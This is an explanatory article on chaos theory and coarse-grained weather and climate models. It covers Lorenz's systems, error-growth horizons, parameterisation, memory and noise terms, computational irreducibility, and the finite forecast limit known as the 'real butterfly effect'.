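# Chaos, coarse-grained models and the limits of long-range forecasting

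## What chaos, coarse-graining and emergence mean

In mathematics and physics, chaos is irregular behaviour in a system that follows fixed, non-random rules. The same starting point always leads to the same future, but two almost identical starting points eventually lead to very different futures. Since no measurement is exact, a forecaster who has the right rules can still make a wrong forecast. The atmosphere is chaotic, and so are some equations that fit on one line.

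Forecasters of large systems face another difficulty. No computer can follow every parcel of air, so weather and climate models divide the world into cells, advance in time steps and keep one set of average values for each cell. Physicists call this coarse-graining, which means describing a system by averages over cells and time steps, or by a subset of its variables, and dropping the rest. In the real atmosphere, the dropped motions still affect the larger ones and sometimes combine into large patterns of their own. Both difficulties affect how far ahead, and in how much detail, anyone can trust such a model. Weather offers the best evidence because forecasters have checked their forecasts against the outcome every day for decades.

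### Lorenz's discovery

Edward Lorenz, a meteorologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, came upon the problem by accident. *The Saltzman–Lorenz Exchange in 1961* (Lewis and Lakshmivarahan, 2024) reconstructs the episode partly from an interview with him. In the 1950s many statisticians held that regression on past weather could forecast as well as the physical equations could. Lorenz set out to prove them wrong with a 12-variable model of the atmosphere, which he ran on a computer with four kilobytes of storage. In 1959, wanting a closer look at one stretch of output, he stopped the machine, typed in a line of numbers it had printed earlier and restarted it. The new run came out nothing like the old one. Lorenz ruled out a machine fault and then realized that the printout gave the numbers to only three decimal places. Over two months of simulated time, the rounding error had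 grown until it overwhelmed the signal.

Lorenz wanted a simpler system that behaved the same way. In 1961 Barry Saltzman, who was studying convection (the overturning of a fluid over a hot surface), showed him a seven-variable model and a run of it that did not settle down. Lorenz noticed that four of the variables soon shrank to almost nothing, and guessed that the other three were keeping each other going. The next morning he ran those three alone and got the same irregularity. Saltzman thought it "a quirk, nothing important". Lorenz was also lucky that Saltzman had set one constant, the ratio of the fluid's viscosity to its thermal conductivity, to 10, which suits water. With 1, which suits air, the solutions would have repeated themselves, and Lorenz doubted that he would have investigated further.

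Lorenz (1963), in *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow*, published the three equations:

dX/dt = σ(Y − X),  dY/dt = rX − Y − XZ,  dZ/dt = XY − bZ

X measures how strongly the fluid overturns, and its sign gives the direction. Y is the temperature difference between rising and sinking currents, and Z is how far the temperature profile from bottom to top departs from a straight line. Lorenz set σ = 10, b = 8/3 and r = 28, where r is the strength of the heating. Together, X, Y and Z make up the system's state, which is all one needs to compute what comes next. Lorenz treated each state as a point in three-dimensional space and the system's history as a curve through it.

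He started the fluid almost at rest. For about 1,650 steps it swung around a steady rate of overturning, each swing slightly larger than the last. Then it began to reverse direction after one, two, three or more swings, in no order that he could see. Yet the curve tracing its state stayed within bounds, and curves from quite different starting points soon joined it on the same thin, two-winged surface. Such a set of states, which a system settles into and keeps visiting, is called an attractor. A small blob of starting states shrinks to about 0.00007 of its original volume after one circuit of a wing. It also stretches, and ends up as a very thin film folded across the attractor. Someone who knows the equations can therefore work out which states are possible on a distant date, but not which one will occur.

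Lorenz also gave a general argument that does not depend on these three equations. A system with a finite number of variables that stays within bounds must eventually return very close to an earlier state. If close states stayed close, the system would then roughly repeat its past. So in a system that never settles into repetition, close states must move apart. This is called sensitive dependence on initial conditions. The gap between nearby starting states grows, on average exponentially, until they are no more alike than two states picked at random.

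He concluded that no method can precisely forecast the atmosphere's sufficiently distant future unless the present is known exactly. He was cautious about applying results from equations to the weather, because the atmosphere may not be a finite system and nobody can observe it for an infinite time. He proposed a test that avoids both problems. If observers could not have told two past states of the atmosphere apart, and different weather followed each, then no forecasting scheme, physical or statistical, could have been right both times. He did not commit to how far ahead the limit lies, writing that it might be "a few days or a few centuries".

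### How fast errors grow

Putting a number on the limit takes a growth rate. The Lyapunov exponent, written λ, is the average exponential rate at which a very small difference between two states grows. To compute it, as the physicists Boffetta, Cencini and colleagues, in *Predictability*, explain, one follows two neighbouring states, takes the logarithm of the factor by which the gap between them has widened, divides by the elapsed time and averages over a long run. A positive λ means that a starting error δ becomes roughly δe^(λt) after a time t. If the forecaster can live with errors up to some tolerance, the forecast is useful until the growing error reaches it, and solving for that moment gives the horizon:

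T = (1/λ) ln(tolerance / initial error)

Because T depends on the logarithm of the starting error, making that error ten times smaller adds only the same fixed amount to T each time, however much harder each tenfold improvement is to get.

A one-line system shows this at work. The logistic map takes a number x between 0 and 1 and replaces it with 4x(1 − x), over and over. It is a close relative of Lorenz's convection model. Lorenz had noticed that the height of each peak in Z almost fixed the height of the next, and he idealised the relation as a rule, now known as the tent map, under which any small error doubles at every step. Angelidis, Makris and colleagues (2025), in *How Far Can We Trust Chaos?*, use the fact that the logistic map is this same rule in different coordinates. Its exponent is therefore ln 2, about 0.693 per step. Here are two runs that start one millionth apart:

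| Step | Start at 0.2 | Start at 0.200001 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.58542 | 0.58538 | 0.00004 |
| 10 | 0.14784 | 0.14875 | 0.00091 |
| 12 | 0.99994 | 0.99983 | 0.00011 |
| 15 | 0.0039 | 0.0107 | 0.0068 |
| 17 | 0.0617 | 0.1625 | 0.1008 |
| 20 | 0.8200 | 0.0314 | 0.7886 |

With a tolerance of 0.1, the formula gives ln(100,000)/ln 2, or 16.6 steps, and the gap does pass 0.1 at step 17. If the starting error is a thousand times smaller, one billionth, the formula gives 26.6 steps and the gap passes 0.1 at step 27. Measuring a thousand times more precisely therefore adds ten steps. Angelidis and colleagues put the gain at about 3.3 steps for each extra decimal digit, so a computer that carries 16 digits loses the true sequence after about fifty steps, even with the right equation and the right starting number.

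Although errors grow on average, the gap between the two runs in the table shrank from step 10 to step 12. Both runs had landed near 0.5, where the curve 4x(1 − x) is almost flat and neighbouring values map to nearly the same result. Near 0 and 1 the curve is steep, and errors grow up to fourfold in a step. Lorenz's convection model also has regions that are more or less sensitive to small errors. For this reason, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chaos* (2008) calls it a myth that chaotic systems are unpredictable, noting that people predict them quite well over short ranges, and better from some states than others. The same entry says that mathematicians and scientists have no agreed definition of chaos, though the test scientists use most is a positive Lyapunov exponent.

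The horizon formula holds only for very small errors, and exponential growth has to stop once the error is as large as the attractor. The formula also assumes a single growth rate, but in the atmosphere errors grow much faster in small eddies than in large storms. In 1969 Lorenz argued that in such flows the horizon may stay finite however small the starting error, whereas the formula's horizon grows without limit as that error shrinks.

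### Cells, time steps and emergence

The equations of air flow describe wind, temperature, pressure and moisture at infinitely many points, but a forecast model keeps only a finite set of values. It divides the air over the globe into layers of grid cells, reaching up to the high atmosphere, and stores one value of each quantity per cell. From these values, the computer calculates how much air, heat and water cross each cell's faces over a short interval, usually between a few minutes and half an hour. It then updates the values and repeats the calculation.

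The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental body whose forecasts many national weather services use, runs one of the finest global grids. Its main physics-based model, as ECMWF (2025) described it, has a horizontal spacing of 9 kilometres and 137 levels, and runs to 15 days ahead. The grid has roughly six million columns and more than 800 million cells. The spacing was still 9 kilometres in October 2026, when ECMWF's *9 km free and open data offers a step change* (2026) announced free access to some of the output. Global climate models have to simulate decades or centuries, so most of them use cells around 100 kilometres across. Halving the horizontal spacing takes about eight times the computing, even with the same number of levels, because the model needs four times as many columns and, since air crosses each cell in half the time, about twice as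 many time steps.

Palmer (2024) points out in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* that a model treats the air inside each cell as completely uniform, which real air never is. A thunderstorm a few kilometres wide fits inside one cell of the finest global weather model, and hundreds would fit inside one cell of a climate model. Such storms carry heat and water upwards, so modellers cannot leave them out and must add a parameterisation, a rule that estimates the effect of unresolved processes from the resolved ones.

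Such a rule has most trouble when small-scale processes organise into larger patterns. Rain falling from a thunderstorm evaporates and chills the air beneath. The cold air spreads along the ground, wedges under the warm air ahead and lifts it, and new storms form along the edge. If this repeats for several hours, it can produce a squall line, a band of storms hundreds of kilometres long that travels as a unit and outlives every storm in it. A squall line is an example of emergent behaviour, in which the interaction of many small parts produces large-scale patterns that are not written into the rules for any one part.

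Emergent patterns can be much larger than a squall line. Slingo and Palmer (2011), in *Uncertainty in weather and climate prediction*, show two satellite images of the Indian Ocean from May 2002. In the first, storms and clusters of storms fill the basin as part of the Madden–Julian oscillation, a pulse of cloud and rain that drifts eastwards around the tropics. A week later the pulse has moved on to Indonesia, leaving two tropical cyclones and an otherwise almost clear ocean. Energy had passed from clouds to systems thousands of kilometres across. Models of the time had difficulty reproducing the oscillation, and missing it causes forecast errors that extend far beyond individual clouds.

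### Where forecasts go wrong, and why forecasters run many

A forecast can fail because of its starting state, its parameters or the structure of its model, and Lorenz's three equations illustrate each. If the starting values of X, Y and Z are rounded at the third decimal, the run eventually diverges from the original. The constants σ, r and b are parameters, which someone has to choose, and a poor choice can change the kind of behaviour as well as its timing. For example, with Lorenz's values of σ and b and r below about 24.74, steady overturning is stable and a small disturbance dies away. Lorenz got his equations by cutting an infinite series down to three terms, and he warned that under strong heating their solutions could not be expected to resemble those of the full equations. No choice of σ, r and b restores the missing terms. This is structural model error, a difference in form between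 the model's equations and the system's true dynamics.

Since no one can remove these errors, forecasters try to estimate how much they matter. They run an ensemble, a set of runs that differ in starting state, parameters or model, to show a range of outcomes. The standard British example is the storm of 15–16 October 1987. Before it, the BBC forecaster Michael Fish told viewers who had heard talk of a hurricane not to worry. He had a single forecast, which gave no hint of the storm. Slingo and Palmer show a 66-hour forecast for the same dates run 50 more times from slightly different starting states. A substantial fraction of the runs develop a deep depression. With these runs, Fish would still not have known that the storm would come, but he would have had good reason to warn people that it might.

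The spread of an ensemble tells forecasters how far to trust the day's forecast. When the atmosphere is in a less sensitive state the runs stay together, and when it is in a more sensitive one they scatter. The percentages in weather apps also come from ensembles. If 15 of 50 runs bring rain, the chance of rain is 30 per cent. That figure is only as reliable as the ensemble. As Slingo and Palmer recount, early ensembles varied only the starting state and their spread was too narrow. The error of the average forecast grew faster than the spread between runs, so forecasters were overconfident. Better-chosen starting states helped, but the gap closed only when forecasters began to vary the model as well, which is good evidence that errors in the starting state were not the only cause.

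A weather forecast starts from the observed present and states what will happen, or how likely it is. A climate projection states how climate would change if emissions and other influences followed a given path. Slingo and Palmer show projections from 21 climate models, all for an emissions scenario called A1B. If the world emits more or less than in A1B, the projections have not failed, because their condition was never met. Projections are also usually less specific than forecasts, meaning that they fix place, time and size less narrowly. "Heavy rain in Lyon on Tuesday afternoon" is much more specific than "wetter winters across northern Europe by 2080".

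The main sources of error also change with the length of the forecast. Over a few days, the starting state matters a great deal. Slingo and Palmer judge that beyond a decade or so, even the starting state of the slow-moving ocean has little influence, and that most of the uncertainty, apart from the choice of emissions path, comes from how the models are built.

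## How a coarse model stands in for what it cannot resolve

A weather model keeps only the average of each quantity in a cell, but its equations also depend on how those quantities vary together within the cell. Suppose half the air in a cell rises at 1 metre per second and holds 12 grams of water vapour per kilogram, while the other half sinks at the same speed and holds 8. The average vertical wind is zero and the average humidity is 10, so a model that multiplies the two averages calculates that no water moves upwards. But the air does carry water upwards, because the rising half is moister, and the average of wind times humidity is (12 − 8)/2, or 2. With the same two averages, the result would be −2 if the rising half were the drier one and 0 if the air were uniform.

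Nonlinear equations in general cause this trouble. Write the true equation as dx/dt = f(x), and let angle brackets stand for averaging over a cell. Then

d⟨x⟩/dt = f(⟨x⟩) + Π,  where Π = ⟨f(x)⟩ − f(⟨x⟩)

Bracco, Brajart and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Learning for the Physics of Climate*, call Π the subgrid-scale term. It would be zero if f were linear. In the humidity example it comes from the flux of 2 that the averages miss. That flux is the average product of the deviations in wind and humidity, and the rising air is 1 above the mean wind and 2 above the mean humidity. The equation for how this average product changes contains averages of products of three deviations, the equation for those contains products of four, and so on. This is called the closure problem. Modellers have to end the chain by assuming a formula, called the parameterisation, that gives the missing term from the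 quantities the model keeps.

### Clouds and convection

One common formula, Π = ν∇²⟨x⟩, treats small eddies as a stronger kind of molecular diffusion. It spreads heat or moisture from where there is more to where there is less, at a rate that depends on the number ν. This suits small eddies better than thunderstorms, which can lift air from near the ground past many model levels. Clouds also require much more than a mixing rate. In *Cloud Parametrization*, Jakob lists what a large-scale model must represent about them, including their vertical extent, the size and shape of their particles, how fast condensed water turns to rain, and how much heat, vapour and momentum convective clouds carry. Much of this happens on scales far smaller than a grid cell.

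The simplest convection schemes pull the temperature and humidity of an unstable column of air towards a fixed vertical profile, without representing individual clouds. Christensen and Zanna (2022), in *Parametrization in Weather and Climate Models*, say that even simple approaches like this can be effective, and that the simulation would not stay stable without a convection scheme. More elaborate schemes, which are more common, contain a small model of the clouds. Such a scheme uses the cell's temperature and humidity at each level to calculate whether air from below would keep rising. If so, it simulates an idealised plume that draws in surrounding air, condenses vapour and drops rain, and the model adds the resulting heating and drying to the cell averages.

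Schemes like these give the average effect of the storms expected for a given large-scale state. The average is a good estimate if a cell holds many storms, and if storms are much smaller and shorter-lived than the weather around them. The atmosphere has no such gap between scales, and a 9-kilometre cell may hold one storm, part of one or none. Most schemes also work on a single column at a time, so that computers can process many columns in parallel. The cold air that links the storms of a squall line can therefore affect a neighbouring column only through the cell averages.

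Christensen and Zanna note that a model can represent only features at least four to eight times as wide as its grid spacing, which for a 9-kilometre grid means 36 to 72 kilometres. Even kilometre-scale models have to parameterise turbulence, shallow clouds and droplet formation.

An error in a scheme spreads beyond its cell. If the scheme sets off rain too easily, it heats the air in the wrong place. The winds then carry moisture to different cells, which changes the scheme's next input there. Researchers have traced errors in the latitude and tilt of the jet streams in climate models to how the models represent mountain drag. Gottwald, Crommelin and Franzke (2016), in *Stochastic Climate Theory*, cite a finding that ECMWF's model produced unrealistic large-scale weather patterns when it did not resolve small-scale processes well enough. Such faults are hard to track down because an error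 in one scheme can cancel an error in another. Bracco and colleagues say that it is not uncommon for modellers to reach their tuning targets this way, so a model can match today's climate for the wrong reasons.

### Lorenz's second toy model

To see exactly what a parameterisation loses, one needs a system small enough to run in full. Lorenz devised one in the 1990s, now known as the two-scale Lorenz 96 system. In its usual form, eight slow variables X sit in a ring, like readings of some weather quantity around a line of latitude, and 32 fast variables Y belong to each X:

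dXₖ/dt = Xₖ₋₁(Xₖ₊₁ − Xₖ₋₂) − Xₖ + F − (hc/b) ΣYⱼ

dYⱼ/dt = cb Yⱼ₊₁(Yⱼ₋₁ − Yⱼ₊₂) − cYⱼ + (hc/b) Xₖ

The products pass energy around the ring, the terms −Xₖ and −cYⱼ damp the motion, and F drives it. The sum runs over the 32 Ys that belong to Xₖ. *Decomposing Ensemble Spread in Lorenz '96 With Learned Stochastic Parameterizations* (Kühbacher, Crommelin and Kilbertus, 2026) uses h = 1, F = 20 and b = c = 10, which makes the Ys about ten times faster and ten times smaller than the Xs. One unit of model time corresponds to about five days of weather.

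A coarse model of this system keeps the eight Xs and drops all 256 Ys, so it needs a substitute for the last term in the first equation. Researchers usually run the full system, record X and the true value of the term at each moment, and fit a cubic, U = αX³ + βX² + γX + δ. The recorded values vary even at a single value of X, because the same X occurs with many different arrangements of the Ys, and the cubic runs through the middle of them. The coarse model therefore leaves out this variation and uses the same value of U every time X returns to a given value.

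Fitting the coefficients better does not solve this. Kühbacher and colleagues treated the four coefficients as uncertain and drew a different cubic for each run. With a long training record, the plausible cubics were so close together that they looked like a single line, but the band stayed as wide as before. The error is in the form of the rule, so it is a structural model error.

### Memory and noise

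The physicists Hazime Mori and Robert Zwanzig worked out in the 1960s and 1970s what the exact coarse equation contains. Gottwald and colleagues introduce the result with two variables that push on each other: x, which the model keeps, and y, which it drops. Solving the second equation shows that y's present value consists of what remains of its starting value plus the accumulated effect of everything x has done to it since. Putting this into the equation for x removes y, and leaves an equation with three terms. Nonlinear systems have an equation of the same kind:

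dx/dt = R(x(t)) + ∫₀ᵗ K(x(t − s), s) ds + n(t)

R depends only on the current state. The integral is the memory term, in which K measures how strongly the state a time s ago still acts on x through the dropped variables. The last term, n(t), depends on the starting values of the dropped variables. Physicists call it noise because someone who can see only x cannot predict it, although it is not random. The equation is exact. In weather, the cold air left by a storm that ended two hours ago affects the next storm. This effect is part of the memory term, and a scheme that uses only the present cell averages misses it.

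The fitted cubic keeps a version of the first term and drops the other two. Unless those two are zero, any rule that depends only on the current state has the wrong form, as *Memory-Conditioned Flow-Matching for Stable Autoregressive PDE Rollouts* (2026) points out. In the experiments of *Renormalized Reduced Order Models with Memory for Long Time Prediction* (2017), simulations were inaccurate without the memory term, even where it was very small. But the exact equation is rarely usable directly, because calculating K and n means solving a separate equation for the dropped part of the dynamics. *Derivation of Delay Equation Climate Models Using the Mori-Zwanzig Formalism* (2019) notes that this saves no work if the separate equation is as hard to solve as the full system. *Mathematical and Physical Ideas for Climate Science* (2013) reports that climate researchers who derived reduced models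 usually left the memory term out.

Modellers can justify replacing the dropped variables with random noise if those variables are chaotic and much faster than the ones they keep. While a kept variable x barely moves, a dropped variable y goes through many unrelated ups and downs. By the central limit theorem (sums of many independent quantities tend towards a bell curve), their total effect on x is like that of random noise. A very large number of weakly coupled variables has a similar effect. But Gottwald and colleagues stress that both arguments are exact only for infinitely fast or infinitely many variables, and that real applications never reach either limit.

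Theory therefore gives modellers a reason to use stochastic parameterisation, which draws the missing term at random from a range that suits the current state instead of always using the same value for that state. Weather centres also had a practical reason, because their ensembles spread too little. Slingo and Palmer describe early schemes that randomly altered the changes computed by the ordinary parameterisations at every time step. Because models damp small motions too strongly, later schemes return a fraction of the lost energy to the resolved flow in randomly varying patterns.

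### What random terms do to an ensemble

Kühbacher and colleagues used Lorenz 96 to measure how much of an ensemble's spread comes from the starting state and how much from the random terms. Besides the plain cubic and the cubic with uncertain coefficients, they tested a cubic plus a random deviation that keeps part of its value from one step to the next, and several neural networks that learn the whole band. (*Mamba-Assisted Non-Markovian Closure for Reduced-Order Modeling* (2026) describes networks with built-in memory trained on the same system.) They took 300 states from a run of the full system, altered each in 20 ways by about 5 per cent of X's normal variation, and ran every altered state 20 times with different random numbers, for a total of 120,000 runs per random scheme. This let them divide the spread around each of the 300 states into parts due to the altered starting states,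 the random terms and the interaction between the two.

In the full system, nearby runs separated exponentially for about two time units, and the gap stopped growing after three to four units, equivalent to 15 to 20 days of weather. With the plain cubic, all the spread came from differences in the starting states. Its forecasts were among the least accurate, and its spread was much smaller than its error. When the researchers added the persistent random deviation, it caused most of the early growth in spread, the forecasts improved and the spread came much closer to the error. Persistence mattered a great deal. Among the neural schemes, noise that was independent from step to step had less effect, since opposing pushes tend to cancel before they build up. A network that used the previous value of X as well as the current one still gave too little spread.

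The interaction soon outweighed the other two parts, partly because of how the researchers divided the spread. Once runs no longer depend on where they started, the average of any 20 of them is close to the long-run mean, so the averages hardly differ and almost all the spread counts as interaction. The division is therefore most informative about the first few days.

The random terms made the ensemble spread out sooner but no wider in the long run, because the size of the attractor limits how far apart runs can get. All the schemes, including the plain cubic, also reproduced the long-run distribution of X reasonably well. A coarse model can thus have nearly the right climate and still give overconfident forecasts. In every ensemble, even those using the best schemes, the spread was further below the error after two time units than after one. Kühbacher and colleagues caution that Lorenz 96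 favours simple schemes, because its slow variables have a nearly bell-shaped distribution, and that the numbers may not carry over to real weather models.

### Computational irreducibility

In the 1980s, the physicist and computer scientist Stephen Wolfram raised a more basic doubt. He called a process computationally irreducible if no calculation can find its outcome in fewer steps than the process itself takes. He suggested that such processes are common in nature, and that this is why complex systems are so hard to model. Unlike chaos, irreducibility limits prediction even when the starting state is known exactly.

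Wolfram studied computational irreducibility in cellular automata, which are rows of cells that all change colour by the same rule. In the simplest, each cell is black or white, and its next colour depends on its current colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can form eight patterns, so there are 2⁸, or 256, possible rules. Some produce patterns that look random, and Wolfram conjectured that most of the complicated ones are irreducible.

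In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, the physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld (2004) asked whether such automata become predictable if one gives up the fine detail. They grouped the cells into blocks, sorted the possible block patterns into a smaller number of labels, and looked for a rule that works on the labels alone. For every possible starting row, running the original automaton and then labelling the result had to give the same row as labelling the start and then running the new rule.

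Rule 146 shows how this can work. A cell is black at the next step if it and both its neighbours are black, or if it is white and exactly one neighbour is black. The result looks random. But three black cells in a row can come only from five in the row before, so a solid black stretch loses a cell at each end at every step. If the cells are grouped in threes, and a block counts as black only when all three cells are black, the blocks follow rule 128 when read every third step. Under that rule, a cell stays black only if both neighbours are black too, so black regions shrink at a steady rate and one can calculate when they will vanish. Changing a few cells in the starting row can alter more and more of the fine pattern while leaving the block pattern unchanged.

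Israeli and Goldenfeld found exact coarse versions of 240 of the 256 rules. They could not tell whether the other 16, which include the random-looking rule 30, have no coarse version or just need larger blocks than their computers could search. For the 240 rules, the memory and noise terms in the Mori–Zwanzig equation are both zero, because the next row of labels depends only on the present row.

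Their follow-up paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* (2006), includes rule 184, a simple model of traffic on a one-lane road. Blocks of two cells, labelled by how many cars they hold, follow an exact rule of their own that tracks empty road, flowing traffic and jams. Israeli and Goldenfeld also suggest why coarse versions are common. A rule table for blocks of ten cells has about a billion entries, but the eight entries of the original rule determine all of them, so the large table is highly regular. When they generated random rule tables, the share they could simplify rose towards 100 per cent as the tables became more regular. They have not proved that this holds in general.

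Their evidence against Wolfram is weakest for provably irreducible systems, the cases that matter most. Rule 110 was the only one of the 256 rules that had been proved irreducible when they wrote, and the only predictable coarse version they found for it is trivial. The rule never produces the pattern white-black-white-black-white, so a coarse version that records only whether each block of five cells shows that pattern gives "no" for every block from the first coarse step onwards. They did better with a 14-colour automaton that is also provably irreducible, where a simple coarse rule follows three kinds of lasting structure. To get this result, they filled in the parts of the automaton's rule table that its inventors had left open. Wolfram had also accepted that irreducible systems can contain pockets where shortcuts work.

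Wolfram's claim is compatible with Israeli and Goldenfeld's, because his is about the full detail and theirs is about selected features. *Prediction* (2010) observes that the air in an office contains about 10²⁵ molecules, and that nobody could predict any one molecule's path beyond a few collisions, yet the pressure and temperature of a gas follow simple laws. Irreducible detail therefore does not rule out useful forecasts. But Israeli and Goldenfeld searched for whichever coarse description happened to be predictable, whereas a weather service has to forecast rain and wind whether or not an exact coarse rule for them exists.

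Whether a coarse model works also depends on its purpose. Falasca (2026), in *The central role of scientific goals in modeling complex multiscale systems*, added nonlinear links between the slow and fast variables of Lorenz 96, and attached 500 fast variables to each of 20 slow ones. A tiny difference can grow in about 3,800 independent directions in this system. Falasca then fitted a linear model with memory and noise to the slow variables alone, using only data from the undisturbed system. The linear model reproduced the slow variables' distribution and how they vary together over time. When he applied a strong, lasting push to both the full system and the linear model, the linear model also predicted the pattern and timing of the change in the slow variables' average, though it slightly overstated the size.

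The push also changed the variance of the slow variables, but the linear model predicted no change, because a steady push cannot alter the variance in a linear model whose noise does not depend on the state. Adding more small parts does not automatically produce the simplicity that helped the linear model. When Falasca added fast variables to the original Lorenz 96, without the nonlinear links, the slow variables did not become simpler in the same way.

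We can use mathematics to rule out some answers from a model of known form, but we can rarely use it to prove the others right for a system like the atmosphere. The atmosphere lacks the gap in speed between resolved and unresolved motions that would justify treating the unresolved ones as simple noise. Agreement with past data is also weaker evidence than it appears. Falasca points out that models with different parameterisations can closely match the same long-run statistics and still respond differently to the same outside influence. Two climate models could therefore reproduce twentieth-century climate equally well but give different projections for the twenty-first century.

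## The theory of a fixed limit on forecast range

The atmosphere has no gap in scale between the motions a model resolves and those it leaves out, so an error in a small eddy spreads to the eddies around it and then to larger ones, until the forecast for a whole storm is wrong. In *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion*, Lorenz (1969) proposed that in some fluids two almost identical states become as different as two states chosen at random within a finite time, which "cannot be lengthened by reducing the amplitude of the initial error".

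His reason was that forecasts of small motions go wrong faster than forecasts of large ones. Errors in the position and strength of a low-pressure system double in about three days, errors in its clouds double sooner, and errors in the eddies inside the clouds sooner still. In Palmer's example, forecasters have perfect observations and a model that predicts low-pressure systems well for seven days. The remaining error comes from treating the air inside each cell as uniform. If they halve the width of the cells, this error moves to smaller scales, where it grows twice as fast, so the finer model gains only 3.5 days. The next halving adds 1.75 days, and the one after that less than one. The total approaches 14 days but never reaches it. Each halving takes about eight times the computing, so the first three would take about 512 times the computing and add about six days.

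### Why the gains shrink

Palmer's factor of a half is only an illustration. The real factor depends on how the wind's kinetic energy is spread over large and small eddies. Meteorologists describe this with an energy spectrum, E(k), where k is the wavenumber, the number of waves per unit of distance. A large k means small eddies.

Eddies of wavenumber k are about 1/k wide and move at a speed of about √(kE(k)). Dividing the width by the speed gives the time an eddy takes to turn over once:

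τ(k) = [k³E(k)]^(−1/2)

Lorenz took this as roughly the time an error needs to spread from one scale to the next, twice as wide, as *Chaotic measures as an alternative to spectral measures for analysing turbulent flow* (2024) recounts. An error in very small eddies has to climb through every scale in between. For eddies of wavenumber K, the warning time is therefore

T = τ(2K) + τ(4K) + τ(8K) + …

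and each term is the time gained by removing errors from one more halving of scale. If E(k) is proportional to k^(−p), then τ(k) is proportional to k^((p−3)/2), and each halving multiplies the gain by 2^((p−3)/2). For ordinary three-dimensional turbulence, p is 5/3, and the factor is 2^(−2/3), or 0.63. The gains then form a geometric series whose sum is 1/(1 − 0.63), about 2.7 times the first term. If p is 3, the factor is 1, every halving adds as much as the one before, and the total has no limit. The table counts time in units of the first gain.

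| Halvings of scale | Latest gain, k^(−5/3) | Total, k^(−5/3) | Latest gain, k^(−3) | Total, k^(−3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 1.63 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 2.03 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 2.28 | 1 | 4 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 2.68 | 1 | 10 |
| Without end | 0 | 2.70 | 1 | No limit |

Suppose errors in eddies 200 kilometres wide take 10 hours to spoil the forecast of eddies 400 kilometres wide. Under the 5/3 law, removing all errors down to 100 kilometres adds 6.3 hours, and removing errors down to 50 kilometres adds another 4 hours. Even a forecaster who knew the position of every gust could predict the 400-kilometre eddies for only about 27 hours.

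The atmosphere follows both laws. Its spectrum falls roughly as k^(−3) from several thousand kilometres down to several hundred, the scale of large weather systems, and roughly as k^(−5/3) below that. The first few halvings therefore add equal amounts to the forecast range, and the gains start to shrink only at smaller scales. For a pattern 4,000 kilometres wide, if the spectrum changes at 500 kilometres, the first three halvings add one unit each and all the later ones add 1.7 units together, so the limit is 4.7 units.

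The steeper range also hides the effect in present models. In a doctoral thesis, Leung ran simplified turbulence models that included both laws. The k^(−3) range strongly damped the fast error growth expected in the larger eddies of the k^(−5/3) range. Leung concluded that global weather models may show that growth only once they resolve scales of a few kilometres.

### How this differs from ordinary chaos

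Lorenz's convection equations of 1963 describe overturning at a single scale. In that system, as in the logistic map, each tenfold cut in the starting error adds the same amount of time to the forecast, so better data always extends it. Valadão, Aurell and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effects in Turbulence*, found that in a turbulent flow this rule applies only to errors smaller than the speed of the smallest eddies that survive viscosity, because those eddies set the Lyapunov exponent of the whole flow.

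In a wind of 10 metres per second, eddies a kilometre wide turn over in about 100 seconds. Their formulas imply that the smallest eddies in the air turn over about 30,000 times faster, in 3 milliseconds, and move at roughly 6 centimetres per second. An error below that speed grows by a factor of e every 3 milliseconds. To extend the forecast by another 100 seconds, an observer would have to divide the starting error by a number with about 13,700 digits.

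Larger errors, which include any that a weather service can hope to have, grow more slowly the larger they get. If δ is the error in wind speed and ε is the rate at which energy passes down from large eddies to small ones, the growth rate is about ε/δ². Adding up the time spent at each size gives

T ≈ T₀(Δ² − δ₀²)/U₀²

where T₀ and U₀ are the turnover time and speed of the largest eddies, δ₀ is the starting error and Δ is the largest error the forecaster will accept. With Δ equal to U₀ and a starting error of 10 per cent of U₀, the forecast lasts 0.99 T₀. Cutting the starting error to 1 per cent raises this to 0.9999 T₀. The tenfold improvement has bought about one per cent more time.

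*The real butterfly effect* (Palmer, Döring and Seregin, 2014) gave this fixed limit its name. Lorenz's question, whether the flap of a butterfly's wings in Brazil could set off a tornado in Texas, was the title of a talk he gave in 1972. Because the talk drew on his 1969 paper, Palmer and his co-authors argue that he meant the fixed limit, whereas most people who use the phrase mean ordinary sensitive dependence. With ordinary sensitive dependence, the forecast for any chosen date tends to the truth as the starting error tends to zero, but with the real butterfly effect this holds only for dates inside the horizon. Palmer calls this a singular limit, because the horizon stays finite for every starting error, however small, and becomes infinite only when the error is exactly zero. His *Quantum Reality, Complex Numbers and the Meteorological Butterfly Effect* gives the example that, beyond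 the horizon, nobody could compute even whether a large weather system turns clockwise or anticlockwise.

Palmer, Döring and Seregin think the effect exists in the real atmosphere only "in an asymptotic sense", for errors much smaller than weather systems but much larger than the tiny eddies that viscosity destroys. They also describe it as intermittent, meaning that small-scale errors ruin some forecasts much sooner than others.

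### What mathematicians have proved

Nobody has proved that air behaves as Lorenz proposed. Weather models approximate the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of a viscous fluid. As long as a solution of these equations stays smooth, it depends continuously on its starting state, so a forecast can stay accurate up to any chosen date if its starting error is small enough. A fixed limit on forecast range is possible only if the flow stops being smooth, or as viscosity approaches zero. Palmer therefore linked the question to one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's Millennium Prize Problems, which asks whether smooth flows in three dimensions always stay smooth.

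OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that a flow governed by the Navier–Stokes equations can develop a singularity in finite time. One of the company's AI systems found the proof, and it was checked in the proof language Lean. *A Simplified Proof of Finite-time Blowup of Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing* (Lei and Ren, 2026) gives a shorter construction, in which a smooth force acts on a fluid at rest. The speed at one point grows without bound in finite time, while the total kinetic energy stays bounded. In another version, the fluid is already moving and the force can be as weak as one likes. According to Lei and Ren, the mathematicians Alpöge and Buckmaster have announced a blow-up with no force.

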